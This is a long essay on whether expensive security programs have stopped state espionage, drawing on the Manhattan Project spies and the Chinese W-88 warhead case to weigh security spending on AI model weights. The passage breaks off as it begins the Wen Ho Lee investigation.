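# Have Costly Security Programs Kept Secrets from State Spies? The Historical Record and What It Implies for AI Weights

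## What counts as a security program working against a state?

A security program is all the people, rules, buildings and technology that an organisation pays for to keep a defined secret from outsiders. Governments have run such programs to protect bomb designs, warhead data, stealth aircraft, ciphers and the files of their own intelligence services, but foreign spies have stolen many of those secrets. This history can help companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) decide what to spend on security, as they face growing pressure to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, from foreign states.

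The research organisation RAND (2024) warned that adequate protection would take far more investment than companies were on course to make. An article in War on the Rocks (2025) called for military-grade safeguards. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, his testimony to a US congressional commission, Lohn (2026) urged Congress to demand assurances that developers can protect their technology before giving them public support. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, quotes Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, as saying the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

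A security program can fail to stop a theft and still have been worth its price. Sceptics argue that the money is wasted because a state that wants a secret badly enough will get it. RAND itself lists severe breaches at organisations that had invested heavily in security, including several US intelligence agencies, Google, Microsoft and the Iranian nuclear program. In December 2026 the New York Times reported that hackers with suspected ties to China had broken into sensitive networks of the CIA and FBI. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* notes that Reuters could not verify the story. The sceptics' facts are mostly right, but they are not enough to show that the money was wasted.

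### Model weights

A modern AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, and they then hold what the model has learned to do. RAND concentrates on weights because producing them takes everything expensive in AI development: data, algorithms and computing power. The computing power alone reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief who has the weights can skip these expenses, but still needs suitable computers and the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The stolen copy then runs without the owner's restrictions or monitoring, and the owner cannot recall it. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, so copying them is easier to notice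 than stealing an architecture, which an engineer can memorize.

### What the money buys

Programs usually begin with clearances. A clearance is formal permission to handle secrets, which an employer or government grants after looking into a person's history, finances and foreign contacts. Compartmentalization gives each cleared person only the part of the secret that their work requires, so that one traitor cannot hand over all of it. Guarded sites add fences, locked rooms, visitor logs and searches for hidden devices. Network defences include encryption, logins that require a physical key as well as a password, and records of who opened which file.

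Counterintelligence is the separate work of finding and stopping foreign spies, for instance by watching a rival service's officers or recruiting one of them. A company can do little of it alone. According to Mehta, Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that AI companies need access to the government's classified threat assessments.

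RAND turns these old ideas into specific measures for protecting weights and sorts them into five security levels by the strength of the attacker each level should stop. Companies would keep the weights on a few dedicated machines. Staff would use the model through an interface that reduces the risk of copying, and the most sensitive kinds of access would need more than one person's approval. At the higher levels, hardware would limit how fast data can leave the system. At 100 kilobytes a second, stealing two terabytes would take about 230 days, which gives the defender a lot of time to notice.

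### Three routes to a secret

RAND counts 38 methods for targeting AI weights, and attackers have already used the vast majority of them. Most of the methods follow one of three routes.

**An insider** is someone with authorised access who takes the secret or passes it on. A spy service can bribe or blackmail an existing employee, or get its own candidate hired. Some insiders volunteer out of conviction. Guards and passwords do little to stop insiders, who are authorised to get past them. The 32 experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed on many points but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

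Spies using **the supplier route** reach a well-guarded target through a less guarded contractor, vendor or partner. Sometimes the supplier holds a copy of the secret, and sometimes spies tamper with equipment or code it provides that runs inside the target's systems. RAND's recommendations for its middle level therefore cover the full supply chain, including air conditioners.

**Remote intrusion** means breaking in over a network, so the spy need never leave home. Lohn attributes most of the major intrusions of the past to ordinary lapses such as default passwords, unencrypted data and logins that asked for only a password. More sophisticated intrusions can use a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about, so even a victim who installs every update on time has no patch for it.

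Real operations combine these routes. A remote intruder using an employee's stolen password looks much like that employee on the network, so measures against insiders also hinder some outsiders. A few methods require someone on site, such as burglary or planting a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Strong protection against one kind of attack does not carry over to the others, so a program with excellent network defences but careless hiring mostly pushes spies towards using insiders.

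### What a state service has that criminals lack

Criminals use all of these routes too, but they generally want money and can try another company if one is hard to rob. A state may want one particular secret, in which case it can't switch to an easier target.

A state can also wait. Security specialists call long-running, well-resourced intruders advanced persistent threats, and RAND notes that most operate for years before anyone discovers them. The officers who run such an operation have legal cover, since their own government ordered it and will not prosecute them. They can also call on professional recruiters of agents. A gang might find or buy a single zero-day, but RAND treats direct access to zero-days at scale as a separate capability, and its experts differed widely over it. A state may also be able to plant weaknesses in products before the victim buys them.

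The budgets are large, though public figures are incomplete. RAND cites a report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. It also cites a US Defense Department budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. An FBI director has implied that China employs more than 175,000 hackers. These figures don't measure how much effort a state would put into any one target.

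An attacker's ability to reuse its tools matters more than the totals. An analyst might price a break-in at $500,000 because the necessary zero-day exploit costs that much to buy or develop. Such an exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. A state that already has the exploit, and the staff and servers to use it, pays far less for one more operation. Operations also require scarce tools and agents, and they risk exposure. Each use of a zero-day exploit gives the victim a chance to find the flaw, and once the maker fixes it, the exploit no longer works against anyone who installs the fix.

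RAND's experts disagreed about how capable the best state services are, though they agreed on what weaker attackers could do. Several national security specialists among them said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the public cases are a skewed sample.

### Four results

Whether a security program works depends on who is attacking. A company can stop every criminal who tries and still be vulnerable to a foreign intelligence service. In later work on protecting the algorithmic ideas behind AI models, RAND asks what security an organisation would need to protect a given insight against an adversary of a given capability. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 described nation-state attackers who use new chains of zero-days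 as "out of scope" for its current safeguards.

The best result for a security program is that the spying state never gets the secret. Outsiders often cannot confirm this, because an undetected theft looks the same to the victim as no theft.

Or the thief gets it late. Many secrets lose value with age, so delay is worth something in itself. Suppose a spy service makes ten attempts a year and each has a one-in-ten chance of success. On average it will succeed after about a year. If better security cuts the chance to one in fifty, the average wait rises to five years, although the theft is still close to certain in the long run. (This treats the attempts as independent. Spies learn from their failures, so the real wait would probably be shorter.)

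A thief may get only part of a secret, which is the purpose of compartmentalization. How much this protects the owner depends on the secret. Half the drawings of an engine might save a competent engineer years of work, while half of a decryption key may be nearly useless.

Finally, the thief may get everything, but the owner may find out soon afterward. The time to detection is the interval between the first theft and its discovery. An owner who learns of the loss can change the keys, alter the design, arrest the agent or at least stop planning around an advantage that no longer exists. Early discovery helps less with weights than with keys, because the owner cannot disable the stolen copy, but the owner can still fix the weakness before the next model is stolen the same way.

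A hypothetical case shows why these differences matter. Two navies each spend ten years developing a new sonar, and the same foreign service steals from both. In the first navy, an engineer hands over the complete drawings in year two, and nobody suspects the theft for another fifteen years. In the second, the spies get nothing until year nine, when they obtain the design of the housing but not the signal processing, and the navy catches their courier within a month. Spies got into both programs, but the first navy's enemy can prepare countermeasures before the sonar enters service, while the second navy has lost very little. Judging programs only by whether spies got in can also make a bad program look good. A third navy might leave its sonar unguarded and lose nothing because no foreign service wanted it.

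### What security costs, and the comparison that matters

A program's direct costs appear in a budget and include guards, background checks, secure buildings, specialist staff and equipment. Security also slows work, and that loss is harder to measure and can easily be larger than the direct costs. For example, a new researcher can wait months for a clearance, and two teams can solve the same problem because neither is allowed to know what the other is doing. Rosen advises AI companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can see. Mehta notes that these steps could slow model development.

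Timing makes this worse. Secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build, as War on the Rocks points out, while leading models improve within months. A talk titled *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimated that the research needed for the highest RAND security level would take perhaps five years, and argued that the expense gives companies the wrong incentives. Advocates of light regulation answer that firms already have strong incentives. That is plausible for ordinary theft but less convincing for theft by states, because the company pays for the whole program while much of the damage from a theft would fall on other people.

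To judge whether the spending was worthwhile, one has to compare the outcome with the program against the outcome without it. A perfect record is the wrong yardstick, since no program on offer would deliver one. The rival's other options belong in the comparison too. Call T₀ the date at which the rival would steal the secret if there were no program, T₁ the date at which it steals it despite the program, and R the date at which it would have the same ability without stealing this secret at all. The rival gets the ability at whichever date comes first, so the program delays it by

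min(T₁, R) − min(T₀, R).

If the second navy had had no security program, spies might have obtained the full drawings in year two. The program delayed that until year nine, but if the rival's own engineers would have built an equivalent sonar by year five, the navy gained only three years, not seven. If secrecy rules also slowed the navy's engineers by a year, the program extended its lead by two years, and those two years have to justify the direct cost. Partial theft and early discovery make the calculation harder, but the method is the same.

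R is very uncertain for AI, and may be early. Lohn estimates that Chinese models have tended to trail the leading American ones by about half a year. The gap is small partly because of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities without taking its weights. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI described distillation campaigns as the core of several Chinese companies' development strategy and said they had significantly shortened development times. Guarding the weights does not prevent distillation. If a developer withholds its best model from the public, however, rivals cannot query it to distil it, so R could be a good deal later.

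We can't observe what spies would have stolen without a security program, and comparing thefts before and after it began is a poor substitute because the number of attacks may also have changed. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* cites a finding by the security firm CrowdStrike that China-related hacking activity rose 150% in 2024. A company that doubled its security budget that year and suffered as many thefts as the year before might conclude that it had wasted the money, even though it had kept thefts level while hacking activity grew to two and a half times what it had been. Evidence from the spies' side is better, where it survives, because it can show what they asked for and failed to get, how long they had to wait, and how far their own scientists had already come.

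## How did Soviet agents get past the Manhattan Project's security?

The Manhattan Project was the American-led program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, at a cost of about $2 billion. Before the war ended, Soviet agents got the design of one of those bombs out of the project's main laboratory. The evidence from the Soviet side is unusually good because American codebreakers read some of the Soviet cables and transcripts of Soviet intelligence files became available in 2009. The spies worked for two rival services, the KGB, which went by other names at the time, and the GRU, the Soviet military's intelligence arm. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview*, Haynes, a historian of Soviet espionage, warns that historians know almost nothing about the GRU's operations, so some spies may remain unidentified.

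### The Army's security program

The US Army took over the atomic work from civilian agencies in 1942, partly because the scientists in charge thought it was the organisation best able to keep a secret. The first aim of security was to keep Germany and Japan from learning about the bomb. According to the US National Counterintelligence Center's history *Security and the Manhattan Project*, project leaders also assumed that the Soviet Union, though an ally, would eventually learn of the work and spy on it.

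General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". People worked in small teams that were not allowed to inspect or discuss each other's work. The Army split up its factory blueprints, forbade suppliers to make and assemble an item in the same place, and spread orders for raw materials over several firms so that nobody could guess what they were for. Most workers did not know what their own plant produced. At one uranium plant, officials gave workers a plausible but false explanation.

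Everyone went through a routine clearance, and investigators looked harder at people with doubtful pasts and at scientists who had recently come from abroad. But trained scientists were scarce and Groves put speed first, so officials weighed the risk each doubtful person posed against their usefulness. The best-known case is J. Robert Oppenheimer, director of the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, where scientists designed the bombs. Oppenheimer had given money to Communist causes for years, and in June 1943 an Army investigator concluded that he "may still be connected with the Communist Party". Groves ordered his clearance three weeks later, calling him "absolutely essential". Groves seems to have been right about Oppenheimer's loyalty. Haynes says the KGB approached Oppenheimer repeatedly from 1941 and he rebuffed every attempt.

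In June 1943 the government's Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, uranium or related subjects. Security staff checked about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for slips. From late 1943, censors also read the mail at Los Alamos. The Department of Energy describes a 9.5-foot fence around the laboratory's technical area, with an alarm, barbed wire and 159 floodlights, and a second fence around the whole community.

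The Intelligence and Security Division ran all this from Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the project had its headquarters and uranium plants. Its investigators belonged to a detachment of the Army's Counter Intelligence Corps, which began work on 18 December 1943. The detachment started with an authorised strength of 25 officers and 137 enlisted agents, and within a year it had 148 officers and 161 enlisted agents in eleven branch offices (Stewart, 2023, *CIC Detachment Activates for Manhattan Project (18 DEC 1943)*). They guarded leading scientists and followed suspects, sometimes undercover, and one agent worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years.

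The project's security agents had a heavy caseload. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* quotes the project's official history, which lists over 1,500 leaks of secret information, more than 1,000 investigations of subversion, about 200 suspected cases of sabotage and about 100 of espionage. Most of the leaks were careless talk. Several Southern clergymen alarmed investigators by preaching about the power of uranium 235, which they had read about in a Bible college's pamphlet. The history blog Nuclear Secrecy estimates that about 485,000 people worked on the project during the war, so even at full strength it had only one security agent for roughly every 1,600 workers.

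Neither Stewart nor the National Counterintelligence Center gives a separate cost for security. Even at $10,000 a year each, a generous figure for the 1940s, the 309 agents would have cost about $3 million a year, a fraction of one percent of the project's $2 billion. Guards, fences and background checks would add to that, but the largest cost may well have been delay. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress that compartmentalization had set the bomb back by eighteen months, because people who each held half of an idea never met. Szilard was one of the policy's loudest critics, and nobody can check his figure. Groves thought the policy had saved time by making people "stick to their knitting". Even a short delay would have been expensive. The project's leaders sought at least $600 million for fiscal year 1945, and at that rate one lost month would have tied up $50 million.

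### The spies and what they passed on

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had joined the Communist Party as a student and fled to Britain in 1933, did the most harm. Britain interned him for some months as a German national, then cleared him for atomic research. Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets* says that by 1942 he had volunteered his services to the Soviet embassy in London. He came to New York in late 1943 with a delegation of British scientists and worked on gaseous diffusion, a way of separating the kind of uranium a bomb needs. In February 1944 he began meeting Harry Gold, an American chemist who carried secrets for the KGB. Fuchs then moved to Los Alamos to work on the theory of the plutonium bomb. The KGB lost track of him for months and found him again only through a visit to his sister. In spring 1945 he drove into Santa Fe and gave Gold the plans for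 the bomb. Historians interviewed for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spies* call this the most damaging leak from Los Alamos and the blueprint for the first Soviet bomb.

Theodore Hall, who also worked on the plutonium bomb, was nineteen. His Harvard professors had recommended him to the project, and he learned its purpose only when he reached Los Alamos. In October 1944, while on leave in New York, he managed with some difficulty to find Soviet intelligence and offered to help because he thought an American monopoly on the bomb would be dangerous. His college roommate, Saville Sax, collected his first report that December. In August 1945 another courier, Lona Cohen, collected a sketch and documents from him and got them past a police search by hiding them in a box of tissues.

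David Greenglass was a drafted machinist whom the Army happened to send to Los Alamos, where he made models of the implosion lens, the part that sets off the plutonium. His brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, ran a large spy network for the KGB. Rosenberg could not visit New Mexico without attracting attention because the Army knew he was a Communist, so he and his wife recruited Greenglass's wife, Ruth, who recruited her husband. The Greenglasses gave Rosenberg notes and drawings, and Gold picked up more at their apartment in Albuquerque.

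George Koval was the only trained intelligence officer among the six. He was born in the United States, moved to the Soviet Union with his parents in the early 1930s and took an engineering degree in Moscow, where the GRU recruited him. He returned under his own name and left the degree off his Army forms. He did very well in the Army's technical training because he had already studied the subject, and the Army sent him to work on radiation safety at Oak Ridge and later at a plant in Ohio. Klehr and Haynes (2023) say in *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* that his information was mostly about plutonium production and polonium initiators, the devices that start the chain reaction. How he got it to Moscow is unclear.

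Oscar Seborer, an Army engineer, came from a family with ties to Soviet intelligence, and two of his brothers also spied for Moscow, according to Newser's *He Handed Them the Formula for the A-Bomb*. The Army still accepted him, posted him to Oak Ridge and moved him to Los Alamos in 1944. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that he passed on information about the bomb's design between 1944 and 1946.

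Clarence Hiskey, a chemist, worked for the project at Columbia University in New York and then at its Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. His contact was Arthur Adams, a GRU officer living in New York on false Canadian papers. Hiskey's former professors had told Army interviewers that he was "an out-and-out Red", but the project employed him anyway.

| Spy | First known handover | When US authorities identified him | What happened to him |
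|---|---|---|---|
| Hiskey | By 1943, possibly 1941 | 1944, through surveillance | Removed from the project; never faced espionage charges |
| Fuchs | By 1944 | 1949, through decoded cables | Served nine years in a British prison, then worked as a scientist in East Germany |
| Hall | December 1944 | 1950, through decoded cables | Never stood trial; became a biophysicist in Britain |
| Greenglass | Late 1944 or 1945 | 1950, through Gold's confession | Received a 15-year sentence |
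| Seborer | 1944 | 1955, through an informant | Fled in 1951; died in Moscow in 2015 |
| Koval | During the war | Years after he had left the country | Returned to Moscow in the 1940s |

Only Hiskey lost his access because someone caught him. Detecting the others took from about five years to more than ten. The public learned about Seborer even later, when *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) named him as the fourth spy at Los Alamos. The paper drew on FBI documents declassified in 2011, according to Live Science.

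### Why the clearances let them in

Fuchs should have been an obvious candidate for the deeper check, because he was German, had recently come from abroad, and had belonged to the Communist Party. But he arrived with an official British delegation, and the Americans relied on the British government to vouch for its own people. This gave Moscow a way into the American laboratory through Britain, where it had already obtained documents. In 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to the British minister who supervised the atomic work, passed Moscow the reports that crossed his desk. Haynes says that for a couple of years most of what the KGB learned about the American project came from Britain.

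It would have been awkward for the Americans to insist on a second check. The two governments had already quarrelled for months over how much to tell each other, and the British suspected the Americans of using secrecy as an excuse to withhold information. An American check probably would not have kept Fuchs out anyway. The project employed Hiskey and Oppenheimer because it needed them, even though investigators had evidence of their politics, and for the same reason it might well have accepted Fuchs, an able physicist who had fled the Nazis.

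The Army's general policy on Communists was stricter on paper than in practice. The National Counterintelligence Center's *German Espionage Ring Captured* quotes a June 1941 rule that barred anyone "strongly suspected" of party membership from sensitive duty. The rule was useless against a soldier whom nobody suspected, such as Koval, and the Army did not enforce it consistently. In 1944 its intelligence staff counted more than 1,100 enlisted men it considered dangerously committed to Communism. The War Department hesitated to act, partly because it feared offending Moscow, and in December it ordered that nobody be removed for party membership alone.

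Investigators' priorities contributed to all of this. Haynes says the FBI and Army counterintelligence both ranked German spies first, Japanese and Italian spies roughly tied for second, and Soviet spies fourth.

### The exception at Los Alamos

The project strictly compartmentalized information between its sites. In June 1943 Groves, Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, agreed on what information Chicago and Los Alamos could share. They named the individuals who could exchange information and prohibited exchanges about production reactors, weapons and schedules.

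Inside Los Alamos the rules were looser. Oppenheimer held a colloquium at which scientists discussed the project as a whole. According to the Department of Energy, Groves complained that there was too much discussion, and Oppenheimer answered that it was good for morale. They compromised by admitting the scientists but not technicians and other staff. Groves still forbade any discussion of production schedules or of engineering details from Chicago and Oak Ridge, although Los Alamos badly needed that information.

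Oppenheimer's concern about morale was reasonable. The physicist Edward Condon decided after a month at Los Alamos that he would be more useful to the war effort elsewhere, and complained that the secrecy policy had a morbidly depressing effect on him. He compared working under it to doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back". Losing many people like Condon might have delayed the bomb, perhaps until after the war.

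However, the compromise admitted people to the colloquium according to their jobs, which were a poor guide to who could be trusted. Fuchs could attend and Greenglass could not, but both were spies. It is hard to say how much more Fuchs learned there. He worked on the theory of the plutonium bomb, so he would have known a great deal about its design even under the strictest version of Groves's own rule, which gave people everything they needed for their jobs. The open discussions probably broadened what he could report, but the core of the theft did not depend on them. Greenglass did not need the colloquium either, because he was making the parts.

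Moscow also had enough agents to work around the compartments. Fuchs, a senior scientist, Hall, a junior scientist, and Greenglass, a machinist, all worked on the same weapon, so Moscow could check their accounts against each other. Koval reported on plutonium production. Russell McNutt, an engineer, refused the KGB's request to move to Oak Ridge, but he reported on the gaseous diffusion plant there from the New York office of Kellex, the contractor that designed it. Compartmentalization works much less well against a spy service with agents in several compartments than against a lone traitor.

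### What counterintelligence did stop

American agents had successes against the Soviets, mostly in California and Chicago. In 1943 the physicist Joseph Weinberg went to the home of Steve Nelson, a Communist organiser near San Francisco, described his work at the Berkeley laboratory and offered to help Moscow. The FBI had bugged the house, and Weinberg lost his place on the project. Berkeley dismissed several other suspects, and the Army drafted some of them into harmless posts where it could watch them. The chemist Martin Kamen lost his job after lunching with a KGB officer posing as a Soviet diplomat. Kamen later testified that they had discussed only nuclear medicine. Haynes thinks that may be true, and officials who act on suspicion alone will dismiss some innocent people.

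Hiskey's case shows how the method worked. In 1944 the Army received a tip that he was a Communist, and its investigators saw him with a man they later identified as Adams. They broke into Adams's hotel room and found notes suggesting that he knew about the project. Hiskey held a commission in the Army reserve, so the Army called him to active duty. The next day he met Adams, then flew to Cleveland to recruit another project chemist, John Chapin, as his replacement. An undercover Army investigator sat next to him on the plane, and Hiskey told him that capitalism had to go and that "some people will lose their heads". A second investigator searched Hiskey's luggage on the way to his new post, a base in Canada near the Arctic Circle, and found seven pages of top-secret notes outlining the whole project. The Army confiscated the notes, and Hiskey never reported the loss.

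Counterintelligence officers did not want to put Hiskey on trial, because a trial would have drawn attention to the bomb. Haynes argues that such officers care more about stopping a leak than winning a conviction, so they remove a suspect well before they could prove anything in court. By that standard they succeeded with Hiskey, but late. Klehr and Haynes cite Russian records showing that in June 1944 Moscow received a letter from Adams with about 1,000 pages of film and samples of uranium and beryllium. In August the head of the GRU passed another 3,869 pages from Adams to one of the officials overseeing the Soviet bomb. Some of this material may have come from someone else, because Adams was visiting Chicago well before Hiskey moved there.

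Adams himself stayed free. The FBI began to follow him in August 1944, searched his room again in October and found notes on the gaseous diffusion plant. A month later he left a New York apartment with a heavy suitcase. It went into the car of the Soviet acting consul, who was also the GRU's station chief. Klehr and Haynes believe the suitcase held the last of his atomic material. The Army did not want an arrest while the bomb was secret. Once the bomb was public, the Justice Department worried that it could not use evidence from illegal break-ins. Adams disappeared in January 1946 and later turned up in Moscow.

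KGB records suggest that the Americans made its work difficult. Haynes calls 1941 to 1943 barren years for its atomic spying in the United States. Security was only part of the reason, since many of the scientists the KGB approached weren't interested. That changed in 1944, when Fuchs arrived and Hall volunteered. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, officials writing the project's internal history that same year believed that prompt action had prevented the loss of "any substantial amount" of information, but they were counting only the spies they knew about.

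### How the spies came to light

Two defectors changed the government's view of Soviet espionage in late 1945. Igor Gouzenko, a GRU code clerk, defected in Canada, and his evidence led to a wave of arrests there. In the United States, Elizabeth Bentley told the FBI about scores of KGB sources inside the government. The FBI had built a large counterintelligence operation against Germany, and it then turned that operation against the Soviet Union. Neither defector led the FBI to the spies at Los Alamos, but after 1945 many more people were looking for Soviet agents.

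The agents' names came from Venona, an Army project to read coded Soviet cables. It began in February 1943, according to Ray Smith, the historian of Oak Ridge's Y-12 plant, and a Soviet mistake in using the cipher made it possible. The first big breakthrough came in 1946. The cables used cover names, so investigators had to compare what a message revealed about an agent with personnel records. Weeks after the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, codebreakers read a 1944 message about scientific work on the bomb. Few senior scientists had worked on those subjects and moved from New York to Los Alamos at the right time, and the FBI soon settled on Fuchs.

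By then Fuchs was a leading scientist at Britain's own atomic laboratory and still spying. MI5, the British security service, could not show him the cable when it questioned him, but he confessed in January 1950. He did not know his American courier's name, but he could describe the man and roughly date their meetings. That was enough for the FBI to identify Gold, whom it had questioned before about industrial spying. Agents found a map of Santa Fe in Gold's home, and he confessed too. He also told them about an Army sergeant in Albuquerque whose name he had forgotten but whose address he remembered. The address led them to Greenglass, who named the Rosenbergs. The Rosenbergs were executed in 1953.

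The KGB had its own form of compartmentalization, under which a courier should not know two agents at the same site. It broke this rule because it was short of couriers, and sent Gold to see both men on one trip. Haynes believes there would have been no Rosenberg case without this mistake.

Hall was never prosecuted, although his real name appeared in a decoded message and the FBI began to investigate him in 1950. Prosecutors could not use Venona in court without revealing to Moscow that the Americans had read its cables, so they needed a confession, a witness or a suspect caught in the act. Hall did not confess, and he had left Los Alamos and was studying for a doctorate in Chicago. Gold had never been his courier and could not identify him. Investigators had at first suspected that Hall was Gold's second contact, but they turned away from him when Gold identified Greenglass. Lona Cohen,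 who could have testified against Hall, fled to Moscow with her husband. The government kept Venona secret until 1995, half a century after Hall's first report reached the KGB. The first messages it released confirmed that he had been a spy.

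## Did China steal nuclear warhead designs from US national laboratories?

China almost certainly obtained classified information about American nuclear warheads by spying. But nobody has publicly established who supplied it, and it may not have come from a laboratory. Soviet records confirmed the identities of several wartime spies at Los Alamos, but the most important evidence in the Chinese case is a document that China's own intelligence service apparently arranged for the CIA to receive.

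### The 1995 document

The United States has three nuclear weapons laboratories: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore, and Sandia. The Department of Energy owns them, but contractors run them. Between 1992 and 1996 China tested a series of smaller thermonuclear warheads, and some American intelligence analysts suspected that stolen designs had helped China develop them.

In 1995 a "walk-in", someone who offers secrets to a spy service unprompted, gave the CIA a secret Chinese document reportedly dated 1988. It contained design information on the W-88, the newest American warhead, and technical information on several others. The W-88 is carried on Trident submarines' missiles. According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, it has an explosive force of about 500 kilotons, some thirty times that of the Hiroshima bomb, but fits in a cone less than six feet tall and 22 inches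 across at the base. A country with warheads this small can put several on one missile, and can also put them on missiles light enough to move by road, which are hard for an enemy to find.

The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent the walk-in. Nobody has explained why China would reveal its own spying. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a history of the affair, lists several theories. China may have wanted to make the walk-in look credible, make its arsenal look more frightening, or set off a disruptive spy hunt in the United States. It may also have made a mistake. Other theories are that a rival of China planted the papers or that the walk-in sold them.

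Analysts also disagreed about where the information had come from. The Energy Department's intelligence officials blamed espionage at Los Alamos. In 1997 a White House official reportedly asked the CIA for an alternative assessment, which played down that conclusion. A panel of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, led by former senator Warren Rudman, reviewed the document in 1999 and still had serious questions about when and why it was written. The panel had no doubt that the document contained highly sensitive facts about seven American warheads, but those facts had circulated for more than a decade among the laboratories, the rest of the Energy Department, the Defense Department and private contractors. Key data on the W-88 had been available to many government and military organisations since at least 1983.

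A spy service that sends a false defector has to give him some true material, or nobody will believe the rest. So the document is good evidence that China had the information, but not of when or where China got it.

### What the official inquiries concluded

The most alarming account came from a House committee led by Representative Christopher Cox. Its report, released in May 1999, said China had "stolen" classified information on the neutron bomb, which kills mainly through radiation, and on seven warheads, including every one then deployed on American ballistic missiles. The committee said the thefts had given China design information "on a par with our own" and saved it years of work. It judged that China would use the information in its next generation of warheads and that the spying was "almost certainly" still going on. It argued in part that China could not have developed such advanced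 warheads alone with only 45 nuclear tests, compared with about 1,030 by the United States.

The committee had little time to check any of this. The House had set it up to investigate satellite launches in China, and its staff learned of the W-88 loss only in mid-October 1998. John Spratt, a Democratic member, writes in the Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* that the committee heard testimony about the losses at two hearings, the second on 16 December. He says it compiled a much thinner record on them than on the satellites. The committee approved its report unanimously two weeks later, but the Los Angeles Times' *Critics Assail Contents of Report on China Spying* (1999) reported that the administration, outside experts and even some committee members challenged its more explosive conclusions as soon as it came out.

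The intelligence agencies had published their own damage assessment a month earlier. The CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999) describes a team from the CIA, the FBI, the Defense and Energy departments and other agencies, with weapon designers from all three laboratories. Its leader told members to separate what they knew from what they judged, what they speculated and what they could not know. Their unclassified conclusions, available as the Arms Control Association's *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment*, are firm about the spying and cautious about nearly everything else:

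- China obtained classified weapons information by espionage, including at least basic design information on several modern warheads and their reentry vehicles, the shells that protect warheads as they fall through the atmosphere. The W-88 was one of them.
- The information "probably accelerated" China's work on future weapons by steering it away from less promising designs.
- The team did not know whether China had any blueprints or design documents, and thought it more likely to use the information in its own designs than to copy American ones.
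- China had also learned from publications, conferences, press leaks, declassified documents and its own research, and the team could not determine how much each had contributed.
- The spying had not yet led to any apparent modernisation of China's deployed strategic missiles.

Six outside experts under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the assessment and agreed with it. In the CIA's *Introductory Note from the Review Panel* (1999), they added that foreign countries had been obtaining American secrets for decades, and that American research had generally kept the United States ahead of anyone using them. They worried that research cuts were shrinking this lead, which would make each loss more serious.

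President Clinton had asked Rudman's panel to examine security at the laboratories, so it did not try to solve the W-88 case. In June 1999, the panel reported that in most cases the evidence supported "plausible inferences" about who had taken what, but not "irrefutable proof", and that the actual damage was unknown and might be unknowable (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1999). It rejected both extreme views, that China had learned very little and that China had nearly duplicated the W-88, and endorsed the damage assessment.

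The damage assessment deserves the most weight of the three because weapon designers helped write it and two separate panels agreed with it after seeing classified evidence. It supports the Cox Committee's central claim that China obtained warhead secrets by spying, but not the claim that China had caught up with the United States.

### The Stanford critique

Critics at Stanford University went further. *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), edited by Michael May, a former director of Livermore, called the committee's claims of nuclear theft largely unsupported. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had advised Los Alamos during the Second World War, wrote the chapter on warheads. He objected that the committee never said in its public report how much of the stolen information went beyond published reference books. He added that the Chinese device said to resemble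 the W-88 was larger and "not even remotely a copy", and that the W-88 design was itself about thirty years old.

Panofsky also argued that China could not put a new warhead into service without testing it, and in 1996 China had signed a treaty banning nuclear tests. This argument is strong for future designs but weaker for the committee's main worry, which was warheads that China had tested before it signed. Panofsky thought that even in the worst case the loss would matter little militarily, because smaller warheads would mainly help China build mobile missiles that could survive a first strike, and he believed that would make a crisis more stable.

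Nicholas Rostow, the committee's former deputy staff director, replied that its report was "factually accurate" and that almost all its important findings rested on classified information. That may explain why the public version gives so little evidence. But the damage assessment team also worked from classified evidence and reached more cautious conclusions.

The main uncertainty is what China could have done alone. Danny Stillman, a former Los Alamos scientist who had taken part in exchanges with Chinese weapon scientists, argued that China had made important advances without spying. According to Stillman, the Chinese scientists said they began work on small warheads in the 1970s but, for lack of supercomputers, had no success until a test in September 1992. They had an obvious reason to credit their own work, but their account is consistent with the damage assessment, which lists China's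 own research among the sources of its progress.

### Wen Ho Lee

The Energy Department began its inquiry by looking for people who had worked on the W-88 and travelled to China or met Chinese scientists. It settled on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born physicist at Los Alamos who worked on computer codes that simulate nuclear explosions. The Congressional Research Service gives the fullest account of what followed.

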